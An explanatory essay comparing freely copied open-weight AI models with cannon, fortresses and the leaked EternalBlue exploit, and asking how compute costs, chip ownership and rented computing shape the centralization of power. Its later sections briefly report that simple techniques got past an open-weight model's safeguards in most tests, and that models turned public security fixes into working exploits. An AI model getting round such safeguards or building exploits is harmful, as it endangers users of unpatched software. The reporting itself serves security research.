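# How freely copied AI models differ from earlier military technologies, and what that means for the centralization of power

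## Why weapons that many could obtain still favoured large states

An open-weight model is an AI model with trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so others can use the model only through the developer's service. Inference means running a trained model, and inference compute is the computing power needed to do so.

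Cannon and rifles became widely available, yet the largest states often gained most from them. This history is a reason to doubt that open-weight AI models will spread power widely, even though any government, company or armed group can copy them. A weapon is of little use without its complements, the other things it needs to be effective, such as fuel, factories, training, staff work or chips. Complements often bring economies of scale, which means that a unit of military power costs less, or is more effective, as the user gets larger.

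Centralization here means a shift of power into fewer hands. It can happen among states and firms, between a state and its people, or between a ruler and the subordinates who carry out orders. Power can centralize at one of these levels without centralizing at the others. For example, a king with siege guns could subdue a rebellious town but still depend on gunners, paymasters and tax officials who might refuse him.

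### Siege guns and star-shaped walls

Europeans had guns for about a century before they changed the outcome of sieges. The early ones were small and cheap. In 1353, one cost 13 shillings and 4 pence, a fifth of the price of a springald, an older mechanical siege engine (Rogers 1993, *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*). These guns could knock in roofs but not walls, so besiegers still had to starve a town out.

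Rogers places the turning point in the 1420s and 1430s. Gunsmiths had lengthened the barrels, which fired the ball faster, and powder makers had learned to make gunpowder in grains that burned faster. The Norman port of Harfleur held out for more than three months against an English siege in 1440, but in 1449 it negotiated its surrender to the French after seventeen days of bombardment.

Better iron smelting and more experienced smiths also cut the price of cannon by about a third, but sieges remained expensive because an army needed many heavy guns at once, with powder, crews and transport. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows, lances and other traditional equipment. Rogers argues that the central governments of large states could afford this, while their subjects and smaller neighbours mostly could not. Ferdinand and Isabella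 of Spain brought almost 180 siege guns against the Moorish kingdom of Granada in the 1480s, according to *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660* (Parker, 1976). By 1500 every major European state had powerful artillery for use against both neighbours and rebellious subjects.

Italian engineers countered the guns with a new kind of fortress, the *trace italienne*, which had low, thick walls with projecting bastions. The design was mature by the 1520s. Attackers could no longer batter such a town and storm it, so they had to surround it and starve it out, which took far more men for far longer. The new fortresses therefore made war more expensive for both sides. Parker attributes the first large growth in armies, in the 1530s, to these sieges, and finds that the forces paid by the major states grew tenfold between 1530 and 1710. France had about 40,000 soldiers in the 1470s and about 400,000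 in the 1700s.

Infantry weapons were cheap and instructions for using them were openly published, but governments lacked the organization to mobilize, pay and supply large forces. A pikeman's basic equipment cost little more than a week of his wages. In 1607 the Dutch engraver Jacob de Gheyn published a drill book with a numbered picture for every movement of the pike and the gun, and printers soon issued it in French, German, English and Danish, along with pirated versions. Parker argues that the lack of organization stopped armies from growing for some four decades after the surge of the 1530s. Growth resumed in the 1580s, alongside a new wave of administrative reform.

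### The smallest state that could defend itself

The new walls strained the finances of small polities such as Siena and Antwerp. Siena began a *trace italienne* in 1553 under threat from Florence and finished it before the Florentine army arrived. But the city had spent so much that it could not hire enough mercenaries to man the walls, and it soon surrendered. Antwerp started its own fortifications in 1542, and the expense still strained its finances during the religious wars of the 1560s. Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, use these cases to explain why cities that had governed themselves for centuries became part of larger states.

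If an adequate defence costs F a year and a government can collect t a year from each inhabitant, the smallest state that can defend itself has F/t inhabitants. Guns and bastions increased F, which raised this minimum. A larger state also got more protection from each fortress, since walled towns along a border shielded the unwalled towns behind them.

An alliance of cities could in principle have shared the cost of border defences in the same way. But an interior city was protected whether or not it paid, so it had every reason to withhold its money or spend it on its own walls. Even allies distrusted one another's defences. In the Dutch Republic, Delft prevented its rival The Hague from fortifying. When Spain threatened, Delft proposed burning down the undefended town so that the Spanish could not occupy it. A state with the power to tax could override such quarrels.

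Mangini and Petroff tested the argument on more than 6,000 European cities. Artillery-proof walls stood nearer to state borders than earlier walls did, as one would expect if central governments chose the sites. More political borders also disappeared in districts that received such walls, but only after 1600, even though both the guns and the walls were mature by 1525. To explain the delay, Mangini and Petroff point to the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, the first time that nearly every city in their data faced a threat of conflict. The technology alone was not enough to merge cities into states; the cities also had to face a threat of its use.

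Older work on taxation covers t, the other half of the division. Bean (1973), in *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, gave an early economic account in which changes in military technology pushed rulers to develop their capacity to tax. He cites a rise in the Spanish royal treasury's revenue from 800,000 maravedis in 1470 to 22 million in 1504. The sociologist Charles Tilly described a loop in which rulers drew money and men from their cities to fight one another, and the fighting forced them all to build stronger states.

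War was common long before 1500, however, and had mostly failed to produce such states. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, explain the difference by how much money decided the outcome. In their model two rulers have revenues R₁ and R₂, and the winner of a war takes both, less whatever the war destroys. If p is the first ruler's chance of winning and σ is the share of revenue that survives, the first ruler gains from attacking when

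p × σ × (R₁ + R₂) ≥ R₁.

Suppose two rulers have revenues of 3 and 1, and a war between them destroys a tenth of the total, leaving 3.6 for the winner. If money hardly affects the result and each side has an even chance, each can expect 1.8 from fighting. The poorer ruler gains by attacking and the richer one loses, so there is little point in getting richer. If money gives the richer ruler a 90 percent chance of winning, he can expect 3.24 and attacks, while his neighbour can expect only 0.36. Raising more revenue is then worthwhile for any ruler who can do so easily. A ruler whose nobles and provinces resist central taxation may sensibly give up trying, which widens the gap in revenue between states.

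Gennaioli and Voth compared this with 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer power won less than half the time, and a bigger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650, the richer power won more often, and its chance of victory was up to three times that of the poorer side. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue gap was associated with a rise in the richer side's chance of winning from 54.5 to 62.8 percent, while a larger population made no consistent difference. The contrast between the two periods is less certain than the overall link, because the regression for the years before 1650 has only 38 battles and the later estimate is statistically significant only at the loose 10 percent level. Gennaioli and Voth present the results as correlations that fit their theory, not as proof of cause.

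Tax revenues diverged widely between states. Measured against urban wages, England's tax revenue per head rose about tenfold over the period. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth in 1780. By then, Poland's neighbours had begun to partition the country.

### What historians dispute

The Ottomans do not fit a simple account in which guns strengthened states. They broke the walls of Constantinople with a giant bombard in 1453, yet by Gennaioli and Voth's measure their tax revenue per head fell slightly between 1500 and the late eighteenth century. Mangini and Petroff cite work by Miguel Centeno on South America and Jeffrey Herbst on Africa that found a negative relationship between conflict and state formation. They argue that Europe differed because gunpowder reached its rival polities quickly and fairly evenly, so that all of them faced the same crisis together.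 Some historians doubt that one pattern fits every region. *Global Military Transformations 1450-1800*, a collection edited by Black, includes chapters on whether Africa had a military revolution at all and whether China's was a revolution or an evolution.

The argument is disputed for Europe too. The political scientist Scott Abramson found in 2017 that conquerors took large states more often than small ones, and that the location of economic resources predicted state formation better than war did. A rich city could hire soldiers as well as buy guns. Mangini and Petroff reply that the wealthiest cities kept their independence because they could pay for modern walls on their own, while even sprawling empires were vulnerable if they could not move money to the frontier. This reply preserves the argument in a narrower form, in which survival depended on the revenue a government could direct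 to defence, and territory helped only where it brought in such revenue. *War Did Make States* defends the broader thesis against Abramson with new data on how concentrated European territory became.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Michael Roberts, whose 1955 lecture introduced the idea of a military revolution, thought that new infantry tactics had made large standing armies necessary. Parker objected that armies grew first. Roberts credited the Dutch commander Maurice of Nassau with the new tactics, but Spain already had 86,000 men in the Low Countries in 1574, when Maurice was six. In Parker's account, administration and armies grew together, so it is difficult to say how much the cannon contributed to the modern state.

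### Costly weapons and cheap ones

The best-known general rule about weapons and power comes from Orwell's newspaper essay *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), published two months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Orwell proposed that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance, though he expected exceptions. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. A simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", he wrote, so long as nobody has an answer to it. He applied the rule to both the state's power over the individual and the industrial country's power over the poorer one, without separating the two.

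The history of medieval infantry supports his argument. By Rogers's figures, a knight's equipment cost about £32 in the thirteenth century, while a well-equipped archer's cost £1 6s 8d in the early fifteenth century. At Courtrai in 1302, the county of Flanders fielded a larger army than the kingdom of France. Charles VI of France abandoned a plan to train all his subjects with the bow when he saw that the archers could together overpower the princes and nobles. In England, the same level of income from land required a man to own a bow and entitled him to vote.

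The pike fits Orwell's rule less well. It was as cheap as the bow and easier to master, and in Parker's account its low price let governments recruit almost without limit. Once armies grew large, the advantage went to whoever could pay and feed them. Orwell's rule therefore works better when applied to the price of the whole system, including complements such as pay and food, than to the price of the weapon alone.

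Eighty years later Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, asked Orwell's question about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it looked to him like a tank, because only a few giant companies had the expertise, data and money to build such a model. By August 2025, Stanley wrote in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), the answer had become much less clear. More developers could build models, and smaller models could do useful work on a person's own computer. He proposed watching whether training and running models remains big science, whether people can run the models they want on local hardware, and whether open-source models and research stay healthy. He worries mainly about companies and governments that could filter what people learn and record what they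 ask, and says little about armies.

### Money and organization

The adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) helps explain why some rich powers fail with a new weapon. It holds that anyone who wants to use a military innovation needs both the money to buy or build it and an organization able to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. Wealthy states keep their lead when money is the main hurdle, but the leading power may struggle to change its habits when the hurdle is organizational. The Royal Navy, for example, invented the aircraft carrier but used it mainly to find targets for battleships. Early modern siege warfare required both money for walls and guns and a kind of administration that few governments had, which was needed to maintain permanent, drilled garrisons.

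The theory's weak point is measurement. It explains little unless one can measure an organization's rigidity before a defeat, because it is easy to call the organization too rigid afterwards. In his work on terrorist groups and suicide bombing, Horowitz used a group's age as the measure. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum, argued that size would be better, so even sympathetic tests of the theory depend on a disputed choice of measure.

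Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI, comparing it to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to any single weapon. He was writing about narrow systems, each built for one task. Training them could take costly hardware, which favours the rich, but a finished algorithm is software and spreads more easily. Commercial demand would speed the spread further, while purely military uses would stay longer with whoever developed them. He left open which effect would be stronger.

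Open-weight models differ from cannon in four relevant ways. First, a copy costs almost nothing, whereas a foundry had to cast every gun anew. Second, AI can supply some of the skills and plans that weapons need, perhaps including know-how that drill books never recorded. Third, capabilities improve within months, so much depends on the open-weight lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Much also depends on distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one and cheaply transfers part of its ability. Finally, AI may replace soldiers and officials, whom early modern rulers needed to fire guns and collect taxes.

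## Copying a model is nearly free, but running it is not

An army may get a rifle's design for nothing by copying a captured weapon, but every new rifle it makes or buys still takes steel, machine tools and labour. A trained AI model is a computer file, so anyone who has it can make another by copying the file. Copying the weights adds little to the expense, which comes mainly from three other costs: training the model, keeping one copy ready to run, and running it on many tasks.

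The developer pays for training once, however many people later use the result. Copying costs no more than a download. To hold a copy ready, a user needs chips with enough memory for the whole model, even if it answers only one question a day. Running the model takes computing for every piece of text it reads or writes, so this cost rises with use. If holding a copy costs H a year and each task costs r to run, a user who carries out N tasks a year pays, for each task, about

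H/N + r.

Training does not appear in the formula because the developer has already paid for it, and the download is too cheap to matter.

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the costs of research and training but still has to pay to run the model. Research and training took a larger share of OpenAI's computing in 2024, so the share of costs that a download would save has been shrinking, at least at OpenAI.

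### One running copy of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and the weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many home fibre lines reach, downloading them takes about three and a half hours.

Running K3 is harder, because the whole model has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do AI calculations. Most of K3 consists of 896 sub-networks called experts. It uses only 16 of them for each token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. This reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because different tokens use different experts, so all 896 have to stay loaded.

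The chip maker AMD (2026) fitted K3 onto eight of its MI355X accelerators, each with 288 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). The weights took up 191 gibibytes on each chip, and a million-token text, the longest K3 can handle, would take another 14. The remaining 83 would hold at most five or six more such texts. One loaded copy can serve more users at a time if their texts are shorter, and AMD's settings allow 64 requests of up to about 16,000 tokens each. AMD tested the set-up on 1,319 mathematics problems but published no speed figures.

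Some other chips have less memory, so a user needs more of them. The *Kimi K3* installation guide for SGLang, a program that runs models, lists eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, 16 of its B200s or H200s, 32 of its older H100s, or 32 accelerators from either of the two Huawei series it covers. A Chinese buyer who cannot get Nvidia's best chips therefore needs four times as many accelerators to load the same free file.

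Makers seldom publish prices for these accelerator chips. At an assumed $40,000 each, eight would cost $320,000, not counting power, cooling, technicians and the rest of the server. Few households could pay that, but many companies, city governments and well-funded armed groups could.

One copy of K3 needs at least eight accelerators, and a busy service needs more. NVIDIA publishes ready-made configurations for K3 with 16 or 32 accelerators. Thunder Compute, a cloud company, says Moonshot recommends 64 or more for serving the public. Thunder Compute also says that no single server can hold K3, but AMD's test contradicts this.

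The figures should be much the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in early November 2026. The new model also has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more computing used in the later stages of training.

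New versions can cost more to run. According to the cloud company Spheron, Moonshot's earlier K2.7 Code used 32 billion parameters per token, so K3 needs roughly three times as much calculation for each token. Better software can offset some of this. A user's post on Moonshot AI's download page for K3 describes tests in which a small helper model, also free to download, drafted text for K3 to check. On Nvidia hardware, this raised the output for each user from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

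A user who does not want to own accelerators can pay by the token. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Moonshot's prices as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. An AI agent, a model that works through many steps by itself with software tools, might read 8 million tokens and write 3 million in a long run, which would cost $46. The $320,000 for eight accelerators would pay for about 7,000 such runs, so renting makes more sense for a buyer who expects to need fewer, unless secrecy matters or the buyer fears losing access.

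Running a model has an economy of scale, because H/N falls as a machine gets busier. But most of the savings are reached once one server is running around the clock, and renting removes the need for scale altogether. By contrast, a city had to pay for the whole circuit of a *trace italienne* before it had any protection, and it could not rent part of one.

### A release that nobody can recall

A country that sells fighter aircraft keeps some power over the buyer, who will need spare parts, ammunition and repairs. Downloaded weights need no resupply. Umans, a small hosting company, began offering K3 the day it was released, without an agreement with Moonshot, an advance briefing or a revenue-sharing deal. Umans writes in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it had "precisely what everyone else on the planet had: a public download". It relied on the volunteers and companies behind SGLang and a similar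 program, vLLM, which supported K3 the same day, but their software is also free to copy.

A government can suddenly cut off access to a closed model by giving orders to one company. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could not use them at any price until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in the law and national security publication Lawfare, describes the episode. If Anthropic had published the weights, an order could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but the copies already on other people's machines would have kept working.

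Free copying therefore disperses power both among states and within them. The developer's home government loses a means of pressuring foreign users, and governments lose the ability to take a model away from their own citizens and companies by pressuring the supplier. The developer also gives up control, because it cannot see what users do with their copies or withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. The public download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* offers the model under a custom licence. Moonshot could sue a company that breaks the terms, but the licence would hardly restrain an army or a criminal gang.

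Nobody can recall the version already downloaded, but Moonshot could keep its next model closed. How much that would hurt users of the old model depends on how quickly it falls behind newer ones.

K3.1 Pro was close to the best closed models when it appeared. Willison reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 in October 2026, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The poorest user who downloads it gets the same weights as the richest. Siege guns spread less evenly because large states could afford many more of them. Owners of the same model can still be just as unequal in how much they can run it.

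### When running costs outweigh the weights

More computing can improve a model's answers without changing its weights. The model can use it to write out a longer chain of reasoning, try several approaches, and check its work before replying. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compared training to a person's education, and inference to the time they spend on a job. The same person usually writes a better report in a week than in ten minutes.

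*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that ten times more inference can help as much as a three- to tenfold increase in the computing used for pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. The developer pays for more training once, whereas users pay for more inference every time they run the model. In the interview, Ord imagined a system that would cost a dollar an hour to run if its abilities came from training, but $10,000 an hour if they came from 10,000 times more inference.

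Ord therefore argues that heavier inference makes the weights less important. Suppose that training stalls at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, while the inference behind each answer grows a hundredfold. Someone who steals or downloads the weights avoids the training cost but must still pay the full cost of inference, which is now most of the total. In the example above, a $46 run would cost $4,600, and $1 million would buy about 217 runs instead of 21,700. Ord concludes that open-weight models would bring smaller benefits and risks, and that thieves would have less reason to steal closed models.

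The need for chips to run a model favours whoever already has them. A developer that has just trained a model can use the training chips to run it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that they could run millions of copies. If each task needs a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can do only one percent as many tasks. But a developer that can run only tens of thousands of copies can still run far more than someone who downloaded the model and has one server.

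Ord makes an exception for users who need only a few hard answers, such as someone seeking the information needed to get chemical or biological weapons. Such a person can spend heavily on a few questions without having to run the model at scale. When more inference improves the answers, more models become good enough for that purpose, including weaker ones that are free to download, so open weights become more useful to this user.

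The argument also depends on where developers spend the extra inference. Ord notes that they can spend it during training, by having a model work on problems for a long time and then training on the results. The improvement then ends up in the weights, and he thinks the consequences are much less clear.

Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to be an example of this. It has as many parameters as K3, and it scored 61.2 percent on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, against K3's 55.95. Anyone who downloads it gets that improvement without paying more per token, although the total cost would still rise if the model wrote more tokens for each task. Ord's argument therefore works well for users who want work done in bulk, but it does not show that weights are ceasing to matter, because developers have kept adding new abilities to them.

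### What a thousand times more money buys

At $46 a run, $1 million buys about 21,700 long agent runs and $1 billion buys about 21.7 million. Whether the richer user gains a decisive advantage depends on the task.

Some tasks have a threshold, and once the user has passed it, more runs add nothing. A group that wants a working design for a drone part, or a translation of a captured manual, needs it only once. If each run has an independent chance p of success, and the user can recognize a success, the chance of getting at least one in n runs is

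1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For other tasks, output grows in proportion to the number of copies running. A customs service that checks shipping papers, or an intelligence agency that reads intercepted messages, processes twice as many with twice as many copies running.

Only relative effort counts in a contest, such as when two military staffs try to out-plan each other or two governments compete to persuade the same voters. A standard formula in economics gives the side that spends x against an opponent's y an x/(x + y) chance of winning.

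The table applies these rules to the two budgets.

| Task | $1 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance | Success almost certain | Success almost certain |
| Threshold: each run has a 1 in 1 million chance | About 2% chance of success | Success almost certain |
| Scaling: each run handles one case | 21,700 cases | 21.7 million cases |
| Contest between the two users | 0.1% chance of winning | 99.9% chance of winning |

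Ord's exception matters because the poorer user does as well as the richer one on many threshold tasks. But the calculation overstates both users' chances of success. Runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so they are not fully independent, and if the model lacks necessary knowledge, p is zero for everyone. Checking the results can also cost more than the runs. A computer can test software in seconds, while testing a chemical recipe requires a laboratory, materials and somebody willing to handle them. Ord expects extra inference to help most in mathematics, programming and other work whose answers are easy to verify, and in long tasks with many steps.

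When running more copies of a model produces more output, a large state can get more done, but it usually has more to do. If one country has a thousand times the people and budget of another, both can afford to use AI to check the same share of their imports. The larger country has an advantage only if it pays less per run or keeps its chips in use more of the time. Fortification favoured large states more strongly, because even a small town needed a full set of walls.

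Free weights, however, do little to stop a state from centralizing power over its own people. A government with large data centres can use a model to read the messages of millions of citizens, but no citizen could pay to watch the government on that scale, even with the same model.

The poorer side is at the greatest disadvantage in contests. If both sides download a better model, each gets more from every dollar and the odds stay the same. Free weights help the weaker side only if it would otherwise have had no comparable model. The odds in the table assume that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its spending. If it is instead proportional to the square root of spending, because each extra run adds less than the one before, the side with $1 million wins about 3 percent of the time. The formula does not fit attack and defence in software neatly, because an attacker may need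 only one flaw while the defender has to find them all.

### Who owns the chips

Power therefore depends heavily on who has the computing, both for tasks that scale and for contests. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch measures computing in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its top speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

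Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's biggest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

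Smuggling has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing, which implies a total of about 2 million, less than half of what Google owned. Still, at 32 H100s per copy, the smuggled chips alone could hold around 20,000 copies of K3. This conversion is rough because H100-equivalents measure speed, not memory. Export controls on chips have therefore limited how much AI China can run at once, but have left it ample capacity for any task with a threshold.

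The ownership figures have other weaknesses. Epoch AI infers them from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and some chips have several owners. The shares may also change quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. A lead built over several years could therefore shrink fast if new buyers bought much of one year's output, though so far the largest companies have been increasing their share.

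In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model strategic competition and assume that a nation's AI power depends on the total computing it can use. They compare this to air power, where a country that borrows another's airfields or aircraft carriers may lose access to them in a crisis. Their measure suits contests and tasks that scale with computing, but it would miss what a small country or armed group can do with a single server.

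Clancy and Naugle also point out that data centres, like airfields, are in known places where an enemy can strike them, and they cite Iran's use of drones against data centres. A model file with thousands of copies has no single location to strike. But according to Ord, inference does not need the giant sites that large training runs do. A country that expects attack could spread its accelerators over many smaller buildings.

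### Rented computing and what a provider can refuse

The use of computing may be less concentrated than its ownership, because the big owners rent much of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most powerful AI developers but own very little of the computing they use. In 2026, Anthropic even agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor that develops the Grok models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes this deal and estimates that the five developers with the most computing had access to less than half the world's supply at the end of 2025.

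Small users can rent hardware too. Google Cloud supported K3 on groups of two or four machines from the day it was released. A ministry in a country with no AI chips could download K3 in an afternoon and rent machines to run it that evening. On this view, concentrated ownership of hardware doesn't prevent wide use, just as the small number of aircraft makers doesn't prevent most people from flying.

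The reply is persuasive for modest needs, but computing that the top developers do not use is not necessarily idle. Much of it is used to choose advertisements and social media posts, generate images or run other companies' models. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an accelerator had risen by about 30 percent so far that year. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

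The largest developers may also take much of the spare computing power. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and expand a third faster than the total, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. In a shortage, a poor government that rents by the hour would probably lose out to companies with long contracts.

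A cloud provider can also refuse service, even in the middle of a war. It can close a customer's account, leave a whole country unserved or forbid certain kinds of work, and its own government can press it to do so. In November 2026 TechNode ran a headline that Oracle had reportedly cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under pressure from the United States. For a customer without other chips, such a refusal has much the same effect as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June.

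But the customer still has the weights. It can take them to another provider, perhaps in another country, or buy its own server. The more computing it needs, the harder this is. Many companies can supply eight accelerators, and a government would struggle to track every such sale or lease. Only a handful can supply a hundred thousand, and most of those companies are American.

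## What happened when software weapons were freely copied

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in other software, for example to run commands on someone else's computer. Anyone who has the file can copy it for free, as with a model's weights. The closest precedent for a freely copied AI model is therefore EternalBlue, an exploit that leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2017.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

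EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former US officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that it had been stolen. Microsoft published a patch on March 14, 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the exploit online.

The WannaCry attack came on May 12, 59 days after the patch. It spread from computer to computer by itself, locked their files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, which had to cancel operations and appointments. The British health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. In December 2017 the American and British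 governments blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on June 27. It started in Ukraine and also demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It soon reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, and the Danish shipping company Maersk alone expected to lose up to $300 million. NotPetya could also spread without EternalBlue, so it could infect a patched computer that shared a network with an unpatched one. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for the attack. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

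Governments carried out both of the worst attacks, so the leak mainly dispersed power among states. North Korea, one of the world's poorer countries, got a tool for free that the NSA had developed for its own use. But neither attacker gained much of lasting value. WannaCry's ransoms came to less than $150,000, and NotPetya hit companies in Russia as well as Ukraine. Criminals kept using EternalBlue for years, often to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The NSA lost a valuable source of intelligence. Organizations that installed Microsoft's patch everywhere within two months of its release escaped WannaCry, but it disrupted hospitals and others that took longer.

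### A model can look for the next flaw

EternalBlue is useless against a computer that has the March 2017 patch. No patch can make a model useless in the same way, because the model can look for other flaws. A model is also more useful to defenders than a leaked exploit, which shows them only which flaw to fix. Defenders can use a model to find previously unknown flaws in their own software and help repair them.

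In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete exploits by itself, and gave selected defenders access to it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Epoch AI counted around 1,550 serious flaws published by major organizations in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. These figures measure how many flaws defenders found, and give little indication of how many computers became safer.

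Giving only selected users access gave defenders a head start, much as Microsoft's patch did in 2017. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it had deliberately trained to find software flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteer developers should have such tools too, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

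Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI is not a competitor, and it also met no refusals when it used GLM-5.3 to build exploits.

### Turning security fixes into attacks

A patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can work out what flaw the patch fixed. That work used to take experts weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 published flaws took a month or more to exploit.

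In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes into working attacks faster (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Mozilla publishes the source code of Firefox, including security fixes that users have not yet received. The researchers gave the model only what was public when each version of the browser came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

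The $1,000 leaves out much of the effort. The team spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including the test environment and early trials, and a real attacker would have to do some of that work too. Fixes alone were not enough for attacks on the most recent versions, which also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla repaired that flaw on October 27 after the researchers reported it. The team spent roughly another $100,000 on computing without producing a similar attack on Google's Chrome browser. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

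The effect on users depends on how quickly they update. If it takes D days from the publication of a fix until a user has installed it, and E days until an attacker has a working exploit, the user is exposed for

D − E

days, or not at all if the exploit arrives later than the fix. Suppose E falls from 30 days to two. A company that installs fixes within 11 days was safe before and is now exposed for nine days. A hospital scanner that gets one update a year was already exposed for 335 days, and this rises only to 363.

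Slow patchers are nevertheless in more danger than before, because more people can attack them. In 2017 the attackers needed a leak from the NSA. Now a small criminal group could afford to develop an exploit for each new patch and try it on every scanner, factory controller or other machine that is rarely updated. Fast patchers lose much of the safety they gained by updating promptly. In Epoch AI's tests, even a user who had installed every update was vulnerable, because Mozilla had published the fix before shipping it. Only Mozilla could close that gap, by keeping fixes private for longer or shipping them sooner.

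Software with secret source code is harder to attack in this way, but it can be done. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows. It turned eight of them into complete exploits, for about $2,000 each, faster than a typical company would have installed the patches. Mythos Preview is a closed model, and Epoch AI has not run this test on an open-weight model.

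### Taking hacking out of the training data

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro a strong open-weight model that was less capable at hacking. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and practice tasks, but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

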